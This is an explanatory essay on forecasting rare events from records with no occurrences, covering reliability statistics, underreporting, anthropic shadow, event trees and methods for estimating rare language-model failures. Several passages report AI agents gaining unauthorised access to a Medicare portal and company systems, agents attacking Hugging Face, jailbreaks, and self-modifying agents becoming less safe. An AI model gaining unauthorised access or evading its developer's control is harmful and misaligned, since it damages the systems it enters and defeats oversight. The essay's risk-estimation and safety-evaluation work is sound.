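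This argument works only with a strong initial belief that the software has no faults. If total flying time doubles every half-year, the time-invariant rule gives a 50% chance of a failure in each half-year. If the certifiers are 95% sure that there are no faults, the chance is at most 2.5%. The argument also assumes that the software doesn't change.

### When a new version is probably no worse

A strong prior needs justification, and few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by a group that includes Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao, requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. The assessor then reports the least reassuring result from any prior consistent with those beliefs.

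*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives the example of a driverless car whose maker is 90% confident that the car's chance of a fatal accident is at most 1 in 10 billion per mile. The maker wants to be 95% confident that the chance is at most 1 in 100 million per mile.

1. The least reassuring prior puts 90% on exactly 1 in 10 billion and the other 10% just above 1 in 100 million. A car that barely misses the target is the kind of unsafe car most likely to produce a clean record.

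2. The odds that the car meets the target therefore start at 9 to 1, and they have to reach 19 to 1.

3. After n miles without a fatal accident, the odds have grown by a factor of exp(0.99n/10^8). Setting this equal to 19/9 gives an n of about 75 million.

Without the maker's initial confidence, the rule of three would require 300 million miles. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the same approach can bound the chance that software will keep running without failure.

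The method can also use the record of an older version of the system. The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict, because small changes rarely reduce reliability greatly, although they can.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much an assessor can claim for a new system that is probably, but not certainly, no worse than the old one. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's chance of failure each time it has to act is below 1 in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. The 1% and 10% doubts add up to at most 11%, so there is at least an 89% chance that the new system also meets the 1-in-1,000 standard.

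| Tests of the new system without a failure | Worst-case chance of failure on the next use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

Before any tests, the worst case assigns the remaining 11% probability to a new system that always fails. Ten clean tests practically rule that out. But no number of tests can bring the worst case below 0.1%, because the assessor's stated beliefs are consistent with the new system having a failure rate of exactly 0.1%. To go lower, the assessor needs another belief. If the assessor also believes there is a 50% chance that the old system has no faults, 10,000 clean tests bring the worst case down to 0.004%.

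Littlewood and colleagues show that using an old system's estimated failure rates as the prior for a new one can be too optimistic, even if the new one is certain to be no worse. In one case, the old system's possible failure rates average 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 clean tests of the new system, this prior gives a failure rate of 0.9 in 100,000, but the worst case is 2.6 in 100,000, about three times as high. This can happen because an improvement could have turned a bad system, which would have failed the tests, into a mediocre one that might pass them.

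More evidence about the old version doesn't always help either. Suppose the driverless car moves to a new city. Its maker has the same 90% confidence about each city and is 95% sure that the new city is no more dangerous than the old one. Salako and colleagues' formula gives the number of miles the car needs to drive there without a fatal accident.

| Clean miles in the old city | Clean miles needed in the new city |
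|---|---|
| None | 75 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The requirement eventually rises because the maker's stated beliefs allow for the odd possibility that the car is almost perfectly safe in the old city but just misses the target in the new one. A longer clean record in the old city makes this possibility more probable relative to the alternatives. Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject such a belief, but an assessor who rejects it has to explain why and add the reason to the calculation.

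Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has operated in winter and now has to operate in summer, when dangerous conditions are less common. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 driving situations without a failure in winter count for only as much as about 120 in summer. The car stays the same in this example, and they leave software updates to future work.

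### How a quiet record can raise the hazard

The Space Shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident give a 95% upper limit of about 12% on the risk per flight. That limit is more than ten times the engineers' estimate of roughly 1 in 100, so the record did little to show whether their estimate or the managers' 1 in 100,000 was closer to the truth. The loss on the 25th flight was much stronger evidence, because 24 safe flights followed by a loss are about 790 times as probable if the engineers were right as if the managers were. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and lost two crews, a rate of 1.5%.

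These calculations treat the risk as constant, but the safe flights may themselves have increased it. Feynman found that officials had gradually loosened the criteria for approving a launch, accepting problems, such as the eroded seals, that earlier flights had survived.

Suppose the risk was 1% on the first flight, and each safe return led managers to relax their standards enough to multiply the risk by 1.05. By the 25th flight, it would have been 3.2%. The chance of 24 safe flights would have been 64%, compared with 79% at a constant risk of 1%, so the record would have given little sign of the change.

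An observer using the time-invariant rule would have lowered the estimated risk after every safe flight. The chance of 39 safe flights in a row was about 31%. After such a run, the rule would have given a 2.5% risk for the next flight, when the true risk was 6.7%.

Experience can also make an operation safer, since engineers learn from each flight. A forecaster therefore needs evidence about the standards, such as how many inspections managers have dropped and how often they have allowed exceptions to the rules. If those numbers are rising, the forecaster should assume a higher hazard per flight for recent years and recalculate the cumulative hazard.

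### AI systems with a new version every few months

Developers replace AI systems so often that no version builds up a long record. They may still have to justify each release with a safety case, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes as a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. People who write or criticize a safety case have to decide how much the record of earlier versions should count.

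Safety evidence from an old version is most useful for judging a new one when the developer has changed little. A release that only fixes known faults will usually be at least as safe as the one before. If the developer adds an independent monitor that can only block dangerous actions, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed. Evidence about an unchanged safeguard is also relevant to the next version, provided the new model doesn't find ways around the safeguard. Discarding all this evidence would make developers repeat tests whose results they could largely predict.

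The objection is that nobody knows how to measure the similarity between two versions, a problem that Littlewood and Strigini raised about software in general. Retraining a model can change its behaviour in many situations at once. A more capable version may also attempt tasks that the old one couldn't do, and the old record includes no exposure to their risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) therefore calls for safety cases that consider a system's capabilities throughout its life.

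Some agents modify themselves as they work, and the evidence so far suggests that they can become less safe. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that one such agent, which operates a computer through its screen, went from completing 39.5% of unsafe tasks in a safety test to completing 55.3%. In other experiments, agents that had gained experience only on harmless tasks became easier to attack on later high-risk ones, so the experience behind a quiet record can itself make an agent more dangerous.

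The hazard can change even if the model doesn't. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) gives the example of someone discovering a new jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It recommends revisiting a safety case continually. That requires knowing which version each piece of evidence came from, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the tools for tracking this at the scale of the most advanced systems don't exist yet.

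A safety record can cover many tasks but few versions of a system. Suppose a developer has released eight versions, and each has done 100 million tasks without a serious accident. For estimating whether the next version will be dangerous, the sample size is eight, not 800 million. Even if all eight releases were safe, the exact 95% upper limit on the share of dangerous releases is 31%, and Laplace's rule gives a 10% chance that the next one is dangerous. The limit matters because a safety argument should also cover future releases, as *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) says of automated vehicles.

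Small doubts about each release add up. If a developer releases four versions a year, and each has an independent 90% chance of being no worse than the last, the chance that none of the four is worse than the one before is only 66%. If we weight past experience by the same 90% per release, even an endless quiet record is worth at most ten quarters (two and a half years) of experience with the current version.

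It is most reasonable to let the old version's record reduce the testing of a new version, but not replace it. Suppose the old version's rate of serious failure was almost certainly far below 1 in 1,000 tasks, and the developer wants to be 95% sure that the new version's rate is below 1 in 1,000. The steps used for the driverless car give the number of tests without a serious failure needed in the worst case.

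| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 747 |
| 80% | 1,558 |
| 50% | 2,943 |
| No use of the old record | 2,995 |

The old record reduces the testing needed by three quarters at 90% confidence, but by almost nothing at 50%. A developer who claims 95% needs no new tests, so a regulator should examine the basis for that figure closely. The tests also have to resemble real use, including any new tasks people will give the system. For a target of 1 in a million, each nonzero figure in the table is about a thousand times larger.

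## Checking that the silence is real: missing reports and the survival of observers

All the estimates so far assume that an occurrence would have appeared in the record. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, describes a woman fishing a pond with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, but this is little or no evidence about how many smaller fish the pond contains. Likewise, a record with no occurrences is evidence against a high hazard rate only to the extent that an occurrence would have appeared in it.

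### Events that nobody reports

Suppose that each occurrence has a probability d of entering the record, independently of the others. In a short slice of exposure, the chance of a recorded occurrence is then d times the chance of an occurrence, so the chance of a zero record over an exposure T is

exp(−rdT).

An exposure of T therefore counts as only dT. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3/(dT), which is 1/d times the usual one. If d is zero, the record will show no events whatever the true rate is, so it gives no information about that rate.

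Suppose a group of hospitals has performed 30,000 operations without a report of a surgeon leaving an instrument inside a patient. The table compares two assumptions about reporting, using the time-invariant rule for the last three rows.

| | Staff report every such mistake | Staff report one in five |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that count as exposure | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| 95% upper limit on the rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
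| Chance of a mistake in the next 10,000 operations | 25% | 63% |
| Chance of a reported mistake in the next 10,000 | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that a mistake has already happened | 0% | 80% |

Under the flat prior, the chance that at least one unreported mistake has already happened is 1 − d, however long the record. A prior that favours low rates would make this chance smaller. The chance of a reported mistake is the same in both columns, because poor reporting hides future mistakes as well as past ones. But if the hospitals start reporting every mistake, the chance of a report in the next 10,000 operations rises to 63%, even though surgery is no more dangerous than before.

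We can't estimate d from a record with no reports, so we have to estimate it from similar events that did occur. If 50 other surgical mistakes appear in insurance claims, and staff had reported 10 of them, d is about 20% for mistakes of that kind. It may be higher for more serious mistakes, which are harder to overlook or hide.

If d is uncertain, using its average makes the upper limit too low. Suppose d is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. Using the average of 50% gives an upper limit of 6/T, but averaging the chance of a zero record over both possibilities gives 23/T. At a high hazard rate, a zero record is plausible only if reporting is poor, so the lower value of d almost entirely determines the limit. If there is a 10% chance that the reporting system would miss every occurrence, the chance of a zero record is at least 10% at any hazard rate, so no length of silence can support a 95%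 limit.

### Events that nobody has reported yet

Reporting delays mainly affect the latest part of the record. If F(s) is the chance that an occurrence becomes public within time s, the effective exposure is the integral of F(s) from 0 to T. When every occurrence eventually becomes public and the record is much longer than the usual delay, this is T minus the average delay. An average delay of three months hardly matters for a 30-year record, but it matters much more for a new technology whose use is growing. If use doubles every six months, the last three months contain 29% of all the exposure so far.

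Several AI incidents of 2026 became public months after they happened. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, on 19 June. (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives 18 June, the date in the United States.) According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. It emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, and the agency's security staff saw the message the next day. The prime minister announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, 97 days after it happened.

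*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the breach could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and that the government's systems failed to detect it. On 1 September, a forecaster estimating the chance of a first such case would therefore have found none on record, although the breach had happened more than ten weeks earlier.

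Google's case took longer to become public. During a security test in May, its Gemini model gained unauthorised access to the systems of three companies. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that the firm running the test told Google in late July, and that Google at first chose not to publish the incidents because they had caused no damage. Google confirmed them on 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. That was 110 to 140 days after the incidents, depending on when in May they happened.

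Without those questions, the Google incidents might never have become public. A forecaster can't tell a long delay from a missing report until the report arrives. Known cases understate the typical delay because they exclude incidents from May that are still secret. Disclosures can also cluster, because one incident prompts other organisations to check their logs. The late-July notice to Google followed reports that OpenAI agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face. Several disclosures in one month are therefore weak evidence that incidents have suddenly become more common.

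A simple remedy is to end the count before the period for which reports may still arrive. With a four-month allowance, a forecaster working on 1 September would count exposure only up to 1 May. A forecast of whether the event will have happened by 1 September of the next year must then cover 16 months instead of 12, because the event may already have happened during the four months left out.

### Events that would leave nobody to report them

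No human could find human extinction in the historical record. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, still used our survival to bound the risk from natural causes, including unidentified ones. If the extinction rate is μ a year, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−μt). They compared the chance of survival at different extinction rates with the chance at a very low rate, 1 in 100 million a year.

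| Start of the record | Years survived | Rate that makes survival 10 times less likely | Rate that makes survival a million times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Early modern human fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The first of the two limits nearly equals a 90% upper confidence limit, 2.30/T. The rule of three would give 1 in 67,000 for the 200,000-year record.

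These limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. They don't cover nuclear war or human-caused climate change, which our ancestors never faced, but they can help test claims about natural risks that modern life has made worse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a natural disease could have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year only if modern conditions had multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under their lowest limit.

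### The anthropic shadow

Only survivors can examine a survival record, which weakens it as evidence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that survivors will find too few catastrophes in their past and so underestimate the risk. In their example, a volcanic supereruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one.

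If 1,000 planets were in this position, then after a million years the 500 without an eruption would still have inhabitants, and so would 50 of the 500 that had one. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. People who took that frequency as the true chance, which is 50%, would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, whatever the true rate. Ćirković and colleagues therefore conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates from history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

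They expect the bias to affect estimates that rely mainly on traces left on Earth, as many do for asteroid impacts and supereruptions. Evidence from elsewhere, such as stellar explosions in other galaxies, is less affected. *A Pin and a Balloon* accepts the argument and estimates that, in most plausible cases, accounting for the bias shortens the expected time Earth will remain habitable by a factor of 10 to 100.

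Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this kind of selection could undermine their limits. They supposed that humans had to reach some further stage, such as developing language or science, before they could study their past. They calculated how likely the 200,000-year record was, given that humanity had survived to that stage.

In one version, the stage has a constant chance of arriving each year. Even if it normally takes far longer than 200,000 years to arrive, the limit of 1 in 87,000 rises only to about 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. They rise no further because, when extinction is very likely, the few species that reach the stage before dying out reach it early. If a species typically lasted 1,000 years and science typically took a million, those that developed science would do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would find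 a past far shorter than 200,000 years.

Two other versions, in which the chance grows over time or the stage requires several steps, give similar results unless early success is almost impossible. A version in which the stage takes a fixed time gives a much weaker limit. If the stage takes exactly 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of survival count, and the limit rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed time implausible because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

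They also checked their limits against evidence that depends less on our own survival. The highest median extinction rate they found for mammals was 1.8 per million species-years, far below their limit of 1 in 87,000 a year. After correction for gaps in the fossil record, the median lifespan of human-like species is about 970,000 years. One estimate puts supereruptions at one every 17,000 years, about five times as often as that limit would allow if every eruption wiped out humanity. But human communities in South Africa thrived through the largest eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago. Frequent supereruptions are therefore compatible with the limits, provided humanity nearly always survives them.

 

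### Survival as ordinary evidence

Thomas argues that the shadow argument leaves out relevant evidence. Survivors do tend to find too few catastrophes in their past, but their survival is itself evidence that catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel.

Suppose that humanity has survived 11 periods of a million years, with one supereruption in that time. The chance of surviving an eruption is 10%, as before. The table compares a true eruption chance of 50% per period with one of 9%, or 1 in 11, the observed frequency.

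| | True chance of 50% per period | True chance of 9% per period |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

The second row favours the higher rate by about four to one, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. The first row favours the lower rate by about 280 to one. Together they favour the lower rate by about 72 to one, the same ratio as if the eruptions had been harmless.

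The same reasoning applies to the extinction limits, which hold despite an objection from Thomas. Thomas argues that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues should not have treated reaching the scientific stage as given, because humans had to survive to reach it. The full likelihood is the chance that survivors would have reached the stage by now, multiplied by exp(−μt). The first factor doesn't depend on the extinction rate μ, so including it leaves the limits unchanged, even if science takes a fixed 195,000 years.

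The two sides disagree about whether our own existence counts as evidence. Thomas illustrates this with a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose them for having reached 100. If he had chosen ten people at random in their youth and all had reached 100, it would be good evidence. According to the shadow argument, humanity is like the centenarians, while Thomas thinks it is like the people chosen young.

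*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, examines two assumptions that would justify the comparison with the centenarians. One is that we should treat our existence as guaranteed, since we could never have observed its absence. The post tests this with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, survives the first shot, and must then keep the gun or switch for a second round. A player who learns nothing from surviving has no reason to keep the same gun. But planning to keep it gives about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 0.1% for planning to switch.

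The other assumption is that so many planets have life that some observers will survive at any plausible rate, and that we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers at the same point in their planet's history. Our survival is then unsurprising at any of those rates, so the shadow returns. If we instead reason as if we were picked at random from everyone who ever lives on those planets, survival to a late date is again evidence of a low rate, but this choice also brings in a separate argument that humanity's future is likely to be short. An objection in the post is that nobody can say what "the same point in history" means on another planet.

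Thomas's own answer also relies on the assumption, which he acknowledges is contested, that people should match their beliefs to known chances in the ordinary way, without first imagining that they don't know who they are. On that view, a Martian who would have outlived any disaster on Earth should draw the same conclusion from Earth's history as we do. This view seems the better basis for forecasting, since the roulette player who disregards the fact that they survived makes a much worse choice.

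### Questions to ask of a zero record

1. Who would have seen it? List the people and instruments that could have noticed an occurrence, and estimate d from similar events that a second source also recorded. Allow for the possibility that the whole system would have missed it.

2. Who would have said so? If the only witnesses had reasons to keep quiet, lower d. Harmless occurrences need particular care, because their owners may see no need to publish them.

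3. How soon? End the count early enough for reports to have arrived, and extend the forecast to cover the period left out.

4. Would anyone be left to ask? If the event could have killed every observer, treat survival as evidence of a low rate and state that assumption. Count only the years in which the hazard existed.

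## Using near misses, components and test results

When an event has never occurred, even a complete record gives little evidence for one low rate over another. But many disasters require several things to go wrong in sequence, and the earlier failures may have happened often enough that we can estimate their rates.

Engineers set out these steps in an event tree, which starts with an initiating failure and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. The rate of the disaster is the rate of the initiating failure multiplied by each safeguard's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed.

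Suppose 40 similar chemical plants have each run for 25 years without an explosion. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 for the yearly probability of an explosion at one plant. An explosion would require a plant to lose cooling, its automatic shutdown to fail and its relief valve to stick.

1. In those 1,000 plant-years the plants lost cooling 200 times, or 0.2 times a year.

2. The shutdown failed on 10 of those 200 occasions, or 5%.

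3. The valve stuck in 6 of 300 workshop tests, or 2%.

The estimated rate is therefore

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0002,

or 1 in 5,000 a year, a fifteenth of the upper limit. Because the counts are small, chance alone could make this wrong by a factor of nearly three either way. The estimate also covers only the route to an explosion that the engineers thought of.

### When safeguards fail together

The workshop tests measured how often the valve sticks in general, but the event tree should use the chance that it sticks when the shutdown has already failed. That chance could be much higher, because a single cause, such as a careless maintenance crew, might disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

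The table keeps the overall failure rates at 5% for the shutdown and 2% for the valve, and varies how often they fail for the same reason.

| Share of shutdown failures whose cause also disables the valve | Chance that the valve fails if the shutdown has failed | Explosion rate per plant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1% | 2.9% | 1 in 3,400 a year |
| 10% | 11% | 1 in 880 a year |
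| 40% | 40% | 1 in 250 a year |

The estimate changes by a factor of 20, although neither safeguard is less reliable in the last row than in the first.

Assuming that safeguards fail independently can cause a larger error when there are more of them. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 demands, and do so independently, all three will fail together once in a million demands. If a single cause disables all three once in 1,000 demands, they will fail together about 1,000 times as often. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help. Analysts should therefore list what the safeguards share, such as a power supply or a maintenance crew, and look for past cases in which two failed at once.

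### Scoring near misses

In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to score near misses at American reactors. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a guide to the scoring, explains that staff screen every event report that plant operators submit under the reporting rules. If an event could have led to an accident, such as a loss of outside power, staff calculate the chance that it would have damaged the reactor core, given any equipment that also failed. If equipment was out of order but no such event occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

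Suppose a generator is broken for 96 days, which raises the rate of core damage from 1 in 100,000 a year to 3 in 100,000 a year. The score is the extra rate, 2 in 100,000 a year, multiplied by the 96 days, or about 5 in a million. The NRC counts broken equipment as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million. It calls a precursor important at 1 in 10,000 or more and significant at 1 in 1,000 or more.

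Several precursors on the NRC's list for 2024 involved emergency diesel generators at the Susquehanna, North Anna and FitzPatrick plants. The faults lasted between 93 and 195 days, and each scored between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. The list counts one generator failure at Susquehanna twice, once for each of the plant's two reactors, so there were fewer independent failures than precursors.

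Adding up such scores to estimate an accident rate can count the same risk twice. If the chemical plants' safeguards are independent, a loss of cooling has a 0.1% chance of ending in an explosion, which rises to 2% once the shutdown has failed. Scoring 190 near misses at 0.1% and the other ten at 2% gives an expected 0.39 explosions in 1,000 plant-years, nearly twice the 0.2 from the event tree. The total is too high because the scores are raised for the ten shutdown failures but not lowered for the 190 times the shutdown worked. The analyst should either score all 200 losses of cooling at 0.1% or score only the ten shutdown failures at 2%.

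People also disagree about whether a near miss shows weakness or a working defence, as NASA's officials and Feynman did about the shuttle's eroded seals. The same question arises with the AI incidents of 2026. A near miss is evidence of both, and whether it raises or lowers the estimated probability of an accident depends on what the analyst expected. Suppose the engineers had expected two shutdown failures in 200 demands. The ten that occurred would multiply the shutdown's estimated failure rate by five. The valve worked all ten times, but adding those successes to its 300 tests lowers its estimated failure rate only from 2% to 1.9%, so the estimated explosion rate rises almost fivefold. If the engineers had expected 20 shutdown failures, the same ten near misses would have roughly halved the estimated explosion rate.

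### Incidents of a kind nobody has seen

An event tree can't include a failure that nobody has imagined, but past surprises give some idea of how often to expect new ones. The University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* explains a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting Alan Turing. If n₁ of N past incidents were the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about

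n₁/N.

Suppose a company has recorded 40 incidents: 15 leaks, 10 pump failures, 6 power cuts, 3 fires and 6 others that were each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 6/40, or 15%. We can see why by removing one of the 40 at random and treating it as the next incident. Its kind will be missing from the other 39 only if it is one of those 6.

The method worked fairly well on recorded conversations. After the first 100,000 words, it predicted about 2,750 new words in the next 100,000, and 2,510 appeared. After 300,000 words, it predicted 1,427, and 1,572 appeared.

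The method assumes that incidents are independent and that the mix of kinds stays the same, so it may fail when a company adopts new technology. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides incidents into kinds. If the company counted five of the leaks as separate kinds because each involved a different chemical, the estimate would rise to 28%. The 15% is not the chance of a disaster, because a new kind of incident need not be serious.

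### Forecasting an AI model's rare failures

Developers may test an AI model on thousands of queries before release, but users may send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses in testing to forecast failures after release. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a query that normally gets a refusal may occasionally get dangerous instructions. The researchers measure the probability, p, that each test query gets such instructions.

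They then convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores. They plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score against the score, fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest p by the same factor. For example, if the highest p on the line is 10^−6 among 100 queries and 10^−4 among 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. The forecast is then 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

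Jones and colleagues tried this on four Anthropic models, using queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The team did not test increases of more than 1,000-fold in the number of queries, or cases in which users' queries differ in kind from the test queries.

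Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on toxic prompts from real users, measuring the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all 11 models, and in one of the larger misses it was about 60 times too low. One possible reason is that some dangerous kind of query is too rare to appear in the test. If one query in 100 million is of this kind, a test of a million will probably include none, but ten billion queries in use will include about 100. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this training cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60.

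*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that a fixed number of attempts per query only partly determines the results of more attempts, however many queries are tested. Suppose testers try every query once and 1% of the queries fail. If every query has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, about 63% of them will fail at least once in 100 attempts. If instead 1% of the queries always fail and the rest never do, only 1% will fail in 100 attempts.

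Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast a new model's failure rates by having it write the next response in users' conversations with an earlier model. They then compared the forecasts with the rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses when the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulation didn't fully reproduce the conditions of real use. The forecasts for that model were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they were usually better where rates changed substantially.

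### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Some outputs are too rare to appear in any practical test. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often small models, given random text, would choose a particular word or word fragment next. They found the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but they allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

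One approach, importance sampling, uses inputs that make the output more likely and then corrects for over-representing them. If 10% of the chosen inputs produce the output, and each of those that do is 10,000 times as common in the chosen set as in the original set, the estimated probability is 10%/10,000, or 1 in 100,000.

The other approach doesn't need any examples of the output. Wu and Hilton recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes just before choosing a word) and split each set into two parts. They combined every first part with every second part and calculated the share of combinations that would produce the output. Like the event tree for the chemical plant, this assumes the parts are independent.

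Both approaches beat simple sampling. Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two, but it fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found on the same test that importance sampling often estimated zero probability for the rarest outputs, while recombining activations gave estimates that were too high. The paper's own method multiplies the chances of a series of steps towards the output, much as an event tree does. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from one output to another. All these tests used models with at most four layers and outputs of a single word or word fragment, so they are weak evidence about complex failures in large models.

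Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to full responses from larger models. When they took only the most likely response to each of 313 harmful queries, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 random responses per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. They could estimate the probability of a harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling from a version of the model altered to be less safe and correcting for the difference. But rewording a query could change that probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

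In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) make failures common by reversing the effect of safety training, then extrapolate back to estimate how often the trained model fails. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, they could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. The method requires access to the model before and after the training, and the failure must become common when the training is reversed.

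### Counting the zero record once

An analyst can use an estimate built from steps or tests as a prior, then update it on the record of no occurrences. But the estimate may already include the observations in that record, in which case updating would count them twice.

In the chemical plants, the explosion in the event tree could have happened only on the ten occasions when the shutdown failed after a loss of cooling. An analyst who has already used that count learns from the lack of explosions only that the valve worked all ten times. If the analyst gives equal weight to the four rows of the common-cause table, the average explosion rate is 1 in 710 a year. The chance of ten successes is (1 − q)^10, where q is the chance that the valve fails after the shutdown has failed. This is 82% in the first row, 74% in the second, 30% in the third and 0.6% in the last. Reweighting the rows by these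 chances lowers the estimate to 1 in 2,500 a year, mainly because the record is strong evidence against the largest common cause.

An analyst who updated again on 1,000 plant-years without an explosion would count the same ten successes twice and get about 1 in 3,250. Similarly, if a developer bases a forecast on an AI model's test results, only the model's use after the tests should count as new exposure.

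## Worked estimate: the first AI catastrophe

People use the phrase "AI catastrophe" for anything from a few dozen deaths to human extinction, so a forecaster has to define the event before estimating its probability. California supplied a definition in September 2025 with SB 53, a law on the developers of the most powerful AI models. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is one that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

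1. giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;

2. carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;

3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The event to forecast is the first incident that fits this description. The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm from information already publicly available in a similar form. The list of conduct also leaves out some disasters most people would count as catastrophes. If criminals closely supervised a model during a cyberattack that cost $2 billion, the attack would not qualify.

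New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An earlier draft of SB 53, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, also used 100 people. The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, has the same definition as California's law, except that a fall in share value doesn't count as property loss. It also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

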